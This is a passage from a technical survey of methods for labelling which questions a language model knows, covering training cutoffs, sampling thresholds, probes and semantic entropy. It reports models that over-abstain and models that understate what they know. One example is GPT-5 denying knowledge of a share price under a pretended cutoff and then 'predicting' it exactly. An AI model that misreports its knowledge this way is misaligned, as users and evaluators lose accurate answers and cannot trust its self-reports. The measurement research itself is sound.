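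Events from the last months before the cutoff are poor choices for facts the model is expected to know. A test builder can leave them out or, better, keep only those that the model has been shown to answer correctly. *KoAGE* cautions that a correct answer about a word newer than the cutoff may not come from memory, since a reader can sometimes work out a new word's meaning from its parts.

Later training stages complicate the boundary because they can add newer text. OLMo 2, whose training data is public, was trained in a large general stage and then a smaller one on selected text. On van Adrichem and colleagues' verb test, the smaller model's implied year moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024. Someone who took the end of the first stage as the cutoff would have labelled as unknown some material that the model saw in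 the second. The safe boundary is the date of the newest text used in any stage.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such stages could explain why many models have more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade, for example, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. But in their results, eleven models from nine companies have an early changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine changed their training data at the same point. Harder questions from that month on can't fully explain the drop either, because Grok-4 shows no drop there. Perhaps many of the models were trained on the same web data, which became sparser around that date. An early changepoint on its own isn't enough to infer a model's training history, and testers should check whether unrelated models share it.

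### Dates as cues

Many of these questions mention a date. A model that has learned when its training data ends can abstain whenever the date in the question is later. This is sensible and protects users from made-up news, but the model only has to compare two dates and doesn't have to check whether it remembers the event.

FutureBench's figures show how well a model could score by using only the dates of events. Suppose a model with DeepSeek-V3's knowledge answers every question about events before the training cutoff and abstains on every later one. Its AUROC is 1 if the labels come from the dates, and still about 0.80 if they come from which questions DeepSeek-V3 got right. Among the pre-cutoff questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because the rule can't distinguish the events the model remembers from those it doesn't.

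Qian and colleagues' results suggest that real models get some of their apparent self-knowledge from the dates of facts. They asked models to choose a value from a list and, in a separate question, to choose both a value and either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". GPT-5 said it did not know essentially every fact after its measured cutoff. Over the whole set, it was right on 95% of the facts it said it knew and 61% of those it said it did not know, a difference of 34 percentage points. Comparing only facts from the same period reduced the difference to 18 points. The same comparison reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's difference from 17 points to 8.

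GPT-5 also denied knowing 46% of the facts from before its measured cutoff, yet it picked the right value for 75% of those when it had to choose. Qian and colleagues conclude that it understates its knowledge. That is probably partly true, but picking a share price from four options is easier than recalling it to the cent. A model with a rough idea of the price could accurately say that it didn't know the exact value and still choose correctly.

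A model can also apply the date rule with the wrong date. GPT-OSS-120B gave its own cutoff as September 2021, but Pęzik and colleagues measured September 2023, and OpenAI states mid-2024. If the model declined every question about events after the date it gave, it would needlessly decline questions about two years of events. Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error on the financial facts. It kept claiming to know them for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen close to chance.

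The most direct control is to compare known and unknown questions from the same months. Test builders can also leave the date out of a question when the event is identifiable without it, as in "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" Asking the same question with and without its date would show how much abstention depends on the date. These controls matter more if the builder has excluded the months around the cutoff, because a wider gap between the two groups of dates makes it easier for a model to abstain based on the date alone.

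### Pretending to an earlier cutoff

New events accumulate slowly, and each new model's training data covers some of the events that earlier models didn't know about. Telling a model to behave as if its training data ended earlier could create more unknowns. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three models. The instruction changed the answer as intended for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts, such as who was president, 70.0% of questions about word meanings, and only 19.2% of questions that a later event affects indirectly. For instance, a model told that its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, at roughly 50% and 70%.

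Better prompts help with direct questions. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They set a cutoff at or before each event and asked the model whether the event had ever occurred. With a plain instruction, the model gave the required "no" 72% of the time. This rose to 89.5% when the model was told to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before that date.

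Even when a model correctly answers "no", the knowledge may still affect its answers. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with 477 forecasting questions and nine models. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Without any instruction, the models did much better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of that gap. In their written reasoning, the models rarely mentioned anything after the pretended cutoff, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

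The later questions might have been harder. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 provide a check because they fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's stated cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. On these questions, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither model could have known the answers to, so greater forecasting skill doesn't explain its lead on the 2024 questions.

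The most telling result for tests of self-knowledge comes from Qian and colleagues, who measured models' claims to know an outcome separately from their accuracy. When they told models to assume that it was the last day of the month before the one in question, GPT-5's claims fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3 70B's claims fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy. When told that it was the end of December 2020, GPT-5 said that it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" it correctly as $55.51.

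An "I don't know" given after such an instruction shows that the model can role-play. To find older events that the model really doesn't know about, a test builder has to question it about each one.

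## Labelling questions by whether the model answers them correctly

The direct way to find out whether a model knows a reserve player's birthplace is to ask it. A test builder takes questions with recorded answers, asks the model each one several times, grades the replies against the recorded answer and calculates the share that are correct. A threshold turns that share into a label. If the threshold is seven out of ten, a model that names the right town in nine of ten replies is labelled as knowing the answer, while one that names it in only two is labelled as not knowing it. The labels apply only to the model that gave the replies, so reusing them for another model is risky.

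When questions are labelled by whether the model answers them correctly, known and unknown questions can come from the same collection and concern the same kinds of people and the same years. This removes the most obvious cues to the label, such as invented names and recent events. But the labels depend on the prompt, sampling settings and grader, and changing any of these switches some questions between known and unknown.

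### Where to draw the line

The most detailed rule in use is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model not trained to follow instructions, so each prompt showed it four solved questions of the same kind before the real one. They asked each question with ten random sets of solved questions and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per set, for a total of 170. The shares in the table come from their counts for 81,700 training questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database.

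| Category | Rule | Example (recorded answer) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
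| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 34% |

Gekhman and colleagues group the first three categories as "Known", reasoning that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. Similarly, Chern and colleagues count a question as known in BEHONEST if repeated sampling can produce the right answer.

At the other extreme, Cheng and colleagues used the ten-out-of-ten rule to build their "Idk" ("I don't know") dataset. For Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, the rule labels 45% of 11,313 TriviaQA questions as known, but only 25% of those in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

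They also tried all the looser thresholds, down to one right answer in ten, and trained the model on each version of the labels to abstain on the unknowns. The stricter the threshold, the larger the share of questions the trained model handled truthfully. They conclude that strict labels help a model tell what it knows, but their scoring probably explains part of the rise. A right answer earns credit whatever the question's label, and an abstention earns credit on any question labelled unknown. If the model gets a question right eight times out of ten, the strict threshold labels it unknown, so the model earns credit by answering correctly or by abstaining. Under a threshold of seven, the question is labelled known and only a correct answer counts. A model that always abstained would score 55% under the strictest labels.

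Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) labelled questions for CASAL, a method that trains models to abstain when they lack an answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled it known if at least seven were right or unknown if at least seven were wrong. They dropped the remaining questions. In PopQA, a standard set of factual questions, 508 of 645 questions about capitals counted as known for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 33 of 584 about birthplaces did.

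Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, also use two thresholds but keep the questions between them as a third class. They treat these as questions about facts that the model has but can't yet use reliably.

### What ten samples can show

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model gets a question right. If the true rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance of exactly j right answers out of ten is

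C(10, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(10 − j),

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the ten answers are right. For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the chances of seven, eight, nine and ten right answers are 0.215, 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006. They add up to 0.38, so a threshold of seven labels this question known 38% of the time, although its true rate is below the threshold.

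The table applies the same formula to other rates, using Cheng and colleagues' strict rule and CASAL's two-sided one.

| True rate of right answers | All ten right ("known" in Idk) | Seven or more right ("known" in CASAL) | Four to six right (dropped in CASAL) | Seven or more wrong ("unknown" in CASAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |
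| 80% | 11% | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 38% | 56% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 1% | 34% | 65% |

The strict rule often mislabels facts that the model knows well. A question the model gets right 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of being labelled unknown. A rule that requires only one right answer can miss facts that the model rarely recalls. If the model recalls a fact 5% of the time, the chance that the fact never appears in ten samples is 0.95^10, or 0.60. With 170 independent answers, the chance would be about 1 in 6,000. SliCK's real chance of missing such a fact is higher, because 17 of its answers share each prompt and so are not fully independent.

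Drawing more samples makes the estimated rate more accurate, but slowly. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of samples. At a true rate of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten samples and 5 with a hundred. If the threshold is 70% correct, the chance of a wrong label for such a question falls from 38% with ten samples to below 3% with a hundred. A question whose true rate is right at the threshold has about a 50% chance of a wrong label however many samples the builder draws.

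These errors make a model's self-knowledge look worse than it is. A model that could perfectly report its rate of right answers on each question, and abstained whenever that rate was below 70%, would abstain on every question with a rate of 60%. CASAL's labels would count more than a third of those abstentions as mistakes.

### Leaving out the middle

Dropping the borderline questions removes most of the unreliable labels. It also removes the questions on which a model is worst at predicting whether it will be right, which makes its self-knowledge look better than it is.

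Suppose a model correctly decides whether to answer for 90% of clear questions but only half of borderline ones. It would score 90% on a test of clear questions alone. If borderline questions make up 38% of the pool, its score on the whole pool would be 0.62 × 90% + 0.38 × 50%, or about 75%. If they make up 7%, its score would be about 87%.

Both of those shares are realistic. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) applied SliCK to the small open model Qwen 2.5-1.5B and kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions for its main experiments. That leaves out about 38% of its development questions. Yang and colleagues' counts imply that CASAL's rule dropped between 3% and 7% of questions, depending on the question set.

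The number of questions in the middle categories, which the model answers correctly only some of the time, depends on the labelling rule as well as the model. SliCK defines its two end categories so strictly that a single exception moves a question out of them. CASAL draws all ten samples from the same prompt and restricts the model to its likelier tokens, which makes the samples agree more often. A small middle group therefore doesn't mean that the model has few half-known facts.

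The half-known facts can also behave differently from the others. Kaplan and colleagues studied how training a model on new facts damages its recall of old ones. They measured the damage on HighlyKnown questions, which the model answered reliably before the training, and repeated the measurement on the middle categories in an appendix. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on HighlyKnown questions and about 21 on MaybeKnown ones, so testing only the HighlyKnown questions would have underestimated the damage.

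Yang and colleagues chose seven as their threshold after finding that five and six separated the two groups less cleanly. They then confirmed that the model was accurate on the known questions and inaccurate on the unknown ones, but this check could hardly fail because they had defined the groups by accuracy. Using clearly known and clearly unknown questions makes sense for training a model to abstain, which was their purpose. But a test has to predict what happens when people ask their own questions, and some of those will be borderline. The test builder can report borderline questions as a separate group, or skip the threshold and compare the model's confidence directly with its share of right answers.

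### Do unknown questions stay wrong?

Gekhman and colleagues checked their Unknown label indirectly. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on various sets of 6,142 questions with answers, then tested it on questions about other subjects. The training could teach the model how to answer this kind of question, but not the answers to the test. So if the model lacked the facts behind the test questions labelled Unknown, it should still get those questions wrong.

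The model was trained on a natural mix of questions, and training was stopped at the point where it did best on a development set. It then answered 98% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown. Across all the training sets and both stopping points compared, accuracy on Unknown questions never exceeded 3.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK's labels with labels based on P(True), the probability that a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. They showed the model each question with its recorded answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and labelled the question unknown if P(True) fell below a cut-off. They tried every cut-off from 0 to 1. When the two methods labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model got many more of the P(True) unknowns right than of the SliCK unknowns. SliCK's labels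 also got worse when the researchers used fewer than ten sets of examples. They call the comparison preliminary, and it covers a single model.

The check is good evidence that SliCK can predict which questions a model will keep getting wrong. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the facts, because the label and the check both depend on the model producing the answer. A model that has missed a question 170 times will probably miss it again, whether it never learned the fact or learned it and can't retrieve it. The comparison with P(True) has the same bias, because P(True) measures whether the model recognises a right answer, while the check only measures whether the model produces one.

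### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

The strongest evidence against labels of this kind comes from *Inside-Out*, also led by Gekhman. It defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given a way to score answers, a model's knowledge of a question is

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

This is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question. A K of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, which the paper calls full knowledge.

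One of its example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The paper lists two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B answers "BMW" with 76% probability. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them puts the right answer first in three of the eight pairs. Ranking them by P(True) does so in five. A probe on the model's hidden states ranks all eight pairs correctly, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

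Gekhman and colleagues did the same for their 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The candidates for each question were a greedy answer, the 1,000 samples and the recorded answer, if it was not already among them. They compared the probe with three scores that need only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe gave a higher K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best of the other three, which is the relative increase from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

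All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of the questions. These include 9% of all questions on which the probe still ranked the right answer first, so the probe finds the answer to about one in six of the questions that a labelling rule would class as completely unknown. The 9% falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the recorded answer less than a 1% chance.

Chance doesn't explain these cases. For questions about spouses, the paper's counts imply roughly 220 different answers per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

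The result depends on a trained probe, a linear classifier that learned from 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The researchers removed overlaps between these questions and the test, so the probe is unlikely to have learned the test answers during training. It also can't have succeeded just by preferring answers that the model is likely to give, since in these cases the model almost never gives the right one. But unlike the other three scores, the probe was trained on labelled examples. With similar training, or a better prompt for P(True), the model's outputs might reveal more and the gap might shrink. For Llama, P(True) already closes much of the gap.

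The study also used one wording per question, although its definition requires an average over all wordings. A probe can rank answers well without giving any of them a high probability. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the best answer a probability of only 0.465.

*Inside-Out* also helps to explain why P(True) did badly in the SliCK comparison, where the goal was to predict which answers the model would produce. A model can recognise correct answers that it can't produce, and *Inside-Out* tests recognition by using each score to rank answers that someone else supplies. On that task, P(True) beat the other two output-based scores in every setting.

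The right label depends on what the test is for. Labels based on correct answers suit a test of how useful the model is to its users, because a user gains nothing from a fact that the model can't produce in 1,000 attempts, and "I don't know" is then the most useful answer. These labels don't show that the fact is absent from the model, so a researcher who wants to know what a model has stored needs a different method.

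### The prompt is part of the label

SliCK's MaybeKnown category shows how much the prompt matters. It contains questions that the model's greedy answer gets right with some sets of solved examples and wrong with others. A quarter of the questions fell into this category. Greedy answers involve no randomness, and the question and format stayed the same, so the examples must be responsible for the difference. For instance, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model answered "Belmopan" with some sets of examples and "Punta Gorda" with others.

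Drawing many samples from a single prompt gives a more precise estimate of how often the model answers correctly, but only for that prompt. Ten samples spread over ten prompts are better evidence of whether the model can use a fact in general than a hundred samples from one. If the self-knowledge test uses a fixed prompt, that prompt should be one of the ten, because abstaining isn't a mistake when the model answers the question correctly only in some other format.

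CASAL's rule counts every reply without the right answer as wrong, including "I don't know". If a model declines a question seven times out of ten, the rule labels the question unknown, and the model then gets credit in the test for declining it, even if it could have answered correctly. Yang and colleagues found that before any CASAL training, Llama-3.1-8B declined between 8% and 18% of the time on questions that the rule labels as known, depending on the question set, which suggests that this problem could matter. They detected refusals by searching for a list of phrases, some as general as "difficult to", so the true figures may be lower. A safer procedure is to require an answer when making the labels and allow abstention only in the test.

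### Lucky guesses

A right answer doesn't always come from knowledge. Suppose a model is asked to name a composite integer (one that is a product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. Since 74 of these numbers are composite, a program that picks one at random is right 74% of the time and meets a threshold of seven correct answers out of ten about three times in four.

Factual questions can have the same weakness if a few answers are very common. In SliCK's training questions, 40% of the "Where is it located?" questions fall into the Unknown category, compared with fewer than 5% of the "Which country is it located in?" questions. Some of this difference may come from the places, which aren't the same, and from the recorded answers to the first kind, which may be a town, a county or a state. But a country is also much easier to guess, especially when the name of a place suggests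 its language.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because a model can make the same guess every time. If it assigns every film with an English title to the United States, it will often be right ten times out of ten. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, kept four types of question, partly because the model had a high share of HighlyKnown answers on each. These ask for the country a place is in, the capital of a place, the language of a work and the country a work comes from. *Inside-Out* classes all four as easy to guess. Choosing types that a small model does well on probably favoured those it could guess.

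Rules that require only one correct answer are vulnerable to a different kind of luck. A guess with a 2% chance of being right has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 160 independent samples. The published answers for Scott McGrew, the WeaklyKnown example, include film director, actor, musician and journalist, which look more like guesses at common professions than a faint memory. The 14% accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions after fine-tuning is consistent with guessing.

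If a model guesses an answer correctly, the question is labelled as one it knows, and abstaining on that question is then wrongly counted as over-abstention. The best protection is to choose questions with many possible answers, none of them much more common than the rest. *Inside-Out* uses questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. It leaves out birthplaces, even though they are hard to guess, because a town, a region and a country can all be correct, which makes the answers hard to grade.

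### Answer keys and graders

SliCK counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the recorded answer. To see how often this rejects correct answers, Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that didn't match. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the recorded answer, two were more specific than it and two were less specific.

Errors can cluster on the same question. If they were instead scattered at random across 170 answers, an error rate of 10% would matter little. For example, the recorded location of Benedict is Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. A model that answered "Minnesota" every time would be right every time, but SliCK would label the question Unknown. The question is also ambiguous, because several American states have a place called Benedict.

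Exact matching does worse as the range of sampled answers widens. *Inside-Out* used hand checks of 1,080 answers to estimate the share of right answers that exact matching would find. The estimates were 20% for questions about spouses, 19% for manufacturers, 35% for authors and 40% for record labels. Exact matching was still more than 98% accurate overall, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. A grader can therefore have high accuracy while rejecting most of the right answers, so test builders should report the share of right answers it accepts.

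For this reason the study used another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, as its grader. The grader followed a fixed series of steps, such as checking whether the proposed answer is a person and then whether it is the same person named in the answer key. In the human check, the grader missed no right answers, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the type of question.

Grading can also be too lenient. CASAL accepts any reply that contains the recorded answer. When asked for Brian Eno's occupation, the model typically lists musician, composer, producer and visual artist, and one match is enough. Longer replies have more chances to match, so a model that writes them may appear to know more than one that answers briefly.

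Repeated sampling can help find errors in an answer key. If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten and the key marks it wrong, either the model has learned something false or the key is missing a correct answer. Checking those questions by hand takes little time and catches labelling errors that more sampling would not fix.

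## Using agreement among answers when there is no answer key

Labelling questions by correct answers requires an answer key, which may not exist. The pool may contain thousands of questions that nobody has time to look up, or the reserve player's birthplace may not be in any database. Some test builders therefore check only whether a model's answers agree with one another. They assume that a model gives the same answer every time when it knows a fact and different answers when it is guessing. The question about LeBron James counts as known if the model names Akron in all ten samples, and the question about the reserve counts as unknown if the model names eight different towns.

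Two methods from 2023 made this idea popular. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, compares a model's main reply with further samples. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) lists five versions, which differ in how they make the comparison. *OpenHalDet* (2026) implements a version that splits the main reply and the samples into sentences. For each sentence of the main reply, it finds the most similar sentence in each sample, then averages how far these matches fall short of full similarity. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the other method, semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024.

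### Semantic entropy

To calculate semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to a question and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. A smaller language model usually does the sorting, and it puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose that seven of ten answers about the reserve's birthplace say Toledo, two say Dayton and one says Lima. The entropy is

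−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or 2.30. This maximum rises with the number of samples, so *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by the maximum, which turns 0.80 into 0.35 for ten samples. Without that step, a threshold chosen for ten samples doesn't carry over to twenty.

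Entropy depends on how all the answers are split, not only on how often the model gives the most common one. If five answers are Toledo and five are Dayton, the entropy is 0.69. That is lower than in the first example, even though the model gives its most common answer less often.

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They graded one answer to each question against an answer key, then checked whether the samples disagreed more when that answer was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model and question set, and the SelfCheckGPT versions had between 0.54 and 0.76. The paper gives two figures for semantic entropy on one model and question set, 0.72 and 0.63, so small differences between the methods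 may come from implementation. Agreement is clearly related to correctness, but an AUROC of 0.75 means that in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the method rates the right answer as more doubtful, which is a high error rate for a substitute for an answer key.

### Turning entropy into a split

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, use semantic entropy to find questions worth training a model on. They label a question unknown if its entropy reaches a threshold, which they choose by giving known questions the value 0 and unknown ones the value 1, then minimising the average of

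(entropy − value)².

The formula for this "dynamic" threshold always gives a value of about 0.5, whatever the model or questions, because an entropy below 0.5 is closer to 0 and an entropy above 0.5 is closer to 1. With ten samples, a question then counts as known only if at least nine answers agree.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | known |
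| 9–1 | 0.33 | known |
| 8–2 | 0.5004 | unknown |
| 5–5 | 0.69 | unknown |
| 7–2–1 | 0.80 | unknown |
| 4–3–2–1 | 1.28 | unknown |
| ten different answers | 2.30 | unknown |

To avoid sampling answers for every new question, the team trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict these labels. The probe's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA stayed between 0.85 and 0.89 when they moved the threshold by up to 0.2 in either direction. So the probe doesn't depend much on the exact threshold, but this result can't show that the labels match what the model knows.

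The training results are better evidence because they involve correct answers. After training on 5,000 medical questions that the probe had classed as unknown, and their answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.0 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answers. It scored 23.3 after training on 5,000 "known" questions and 30.2 after training on 10,000 from both groups. The labels therefore seem to identify questions from which this model has more to learn. On TriviaQA, however, two Qwen models did equally well after training on 5,000 questions of either kind.

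Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, search for questions on either side of the boundary of a model's knowledge instead of sorting an existing pool. One language model writes a question, a smaller target model answers it, and a program calculates the entropy of the reply. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the next question. Its reward is the size of the change in entropy from one reply to the next, so it is rewarded for moving between questions that the target answers confidently and ones that it doesn't. Questions whose replies have an entropy of 40 or less count as within the target's knowledge, and those at 170 or more as beyond it. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 questions fell in between.

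This gap may partly reflect the difference between short and long answers, although Wang and Lu take it as evidence of a clear boundary. They calculate entropy from the token probabilities in a single reply, not from agreement among several. Even a random choice among 100,000 tokens has an entropy of only 11.5 nats, so a value near 200 must be a sum over many tokens, and longer replies will tend to have higher totals. The published examples fit this explanation. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" has an entropy of 27, while "Are there limits to human creativity?" has 211. The creativity question has no factual answer for a model to know. Wang and Lu count the treaty question as known without checking the answer, although Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties.

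### Models that are consistently wrong

A model can give the same false answer every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy measures how likely an answer is compared with the model's other possible answers, which needn't match how likely it is to be true. If the training text repeats a misconception, for example, every sampled answer may repeat it.

In Li, Dai and Li's tests, Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12% of the questions it got wrong on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. When the researchers loosened the threshold so that 80% of right answers counted as certain, 30% of wrong answers on SQuAD also counted as certain, as did 34% on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions.

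Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples for each question a model got wrong and called the error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the greedy answer. They then tested how well semantic entropy distinguished each kind of error from right answers. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

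The low scores follow partly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, so at best the method scores it the same as a right answer that the model also repeats every time. If the model sometimes varies its right answers, they look less certain than the errors, and the AUROC falls below 0.5. Averaging over all errors hides these low scores, because the method does well on the inconsistent ones.

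Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern continues in larger models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

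Some of these errors occur even when the model can answer the question correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put each question six times to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and kept the questions that a model got right every time. They then changed the prompt, sometimes only by adding an instruction to be accurate. The models now got 4% to 14% of those questions wrong, depending on the model, prompts and question set. For example, Gemma 2 9B had called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but it said "pentagon" when the prompt asked for fully correct and factual information.

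Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the models were of these new errors. They set the certainty threshold at the value that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When they measured certainty by semantic entropy, 11% of Mistral 7B's errors on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions still counted as certain. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the figures were 23% and 31%. Across all models and three measures of certainty, the share ranged from 9% to 43%. A split based on agreement would label the questions behind these certain errors as known and give the model credit for false answers.

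Long replies add another difficulty, because a false claim can make later claims more consistent. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested four Qwen3 models and compared the first false claim in a run with those that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a model has invented a team for the reserve player, the details that follow may vary little because they all fit that team. A test builder who splits long biographies into separate facts should therefore ask about each fact in a separate conversation.

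Abstentions can also look like knowledge. Ten replies of "I don't know" have the same meaning, so their entropy is zero and the question counts as known. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged replies that expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. Such detectors help least when the reply itself shows no uncertainty. As with labels based on correct answers, the remedy for abstentions is to require an answer when sampling. Tan and colleagues removed refusals instead.

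### Models that vary although they know

Disagreement can be misleading too. Suppose a model knows all of Jane Austen's novels and is asked to name one. If it says *Emma* four times, *Pride and Prejudice* three times, *Persuasion* twice and *Mansfield Park* once, every answer is right, but the entropy is 1.28 and the question counts as unknown. Li, Dai and Li attribute semantic entropy's worse results on NQ-Open to this, since its questions are real search queries that often have several valid answers.

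Ambiguous questions have the same effect. One of *KA2L*'s examples of unknown knowledge is a question about the president of "the supreme court of justice" that doesn't name a country. The answer key lists John Roberts, the chief justice of the United States, while several of the model's answers are Spanish names. Another is about the average salary of a working American but gives no year. The ten answers range from about $46,600 to $74,800, and one of them is within $350 of the recorded figure. The model has no stable answer in these examples, though neither question has a single correct answer.

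Grouping can also fail, and it seems to have failed in two other *KA2L* examples. Asked for the main components of the Earth's atmosphere, the model gave some version of "nitrogen, oxygen and argon" nine times and replaced argon with carbon once. Asked which team has won the most Super Bowls, it named the Pittsburgh Steelers seven times, Tom Brady twice and the Green Bay Packers once. These splits should give entropies of 0.33 and 0.80, but the paper lists values between 1.3 and 1.7 for both questions. Three groups can't produce an entropy above 1.10, so the program must have treated different wordings of the same answer as different meanings. The mistake changes the label of the atmosphere question from known to unknown.

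This can happen with place names too. "Akron, Ohio" implies "Akron", but a strict sorter may not count "Akron" as implying "Akron, Ohio". If the model uses each form five times, the entropy is 0.69 and the model counts as not knowing where LeBron James was born. Asking for the town only and checking some of the groups by hand would prevent most such errors.

Even when a question has a single clear answer, models that know it don't always give it. Simhi and colleagues and the earlier *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) both found that models gave many right answers with low certainty on questions they could answer.

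### The circularity problem

If agreement defines which questions are known, it can't also provide fair evidence that a model or method recognises them. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions several times. On 60 questions it repeats the same answer, which is right on 45 of those questions. On the other 40 its answers vary, and its most common answer is right on 10. A confidence score that is high when the answers agree has an AUROC of 1 if agreement also supplies the labels, but 0.74 if the labels come from an answer key.

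Drawing new samples for the confidence score adds some noise but doesn't solve this, because the score and the labels still measure the same property. The comparison also favours semantic entropy over methods that use other evidence, such as P(True). If P(True) correctly gave low values to the 15 repeated errors, it would do worse on these labels.

The same problem affects a test of abstention. A model that answered all 60 questions with stable answers and abstained on the rest would get a perfect score, even though a quarter of its answers were false. If it learned to abstain on the 15 questions it got wrong, its score would fall, because the test would count those abstentions as over-abstention.

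Training a probe can make the circularity harder to see. Yin, Tang and colleagues choose which layer of the model to read by testing probes on held-out questions whose labels also come from semantic entropy. Good results on these questions show that the hidden states predict whether the answers will agree, but showing that they predict correctness requires an answer key.

### When agreement is good enough

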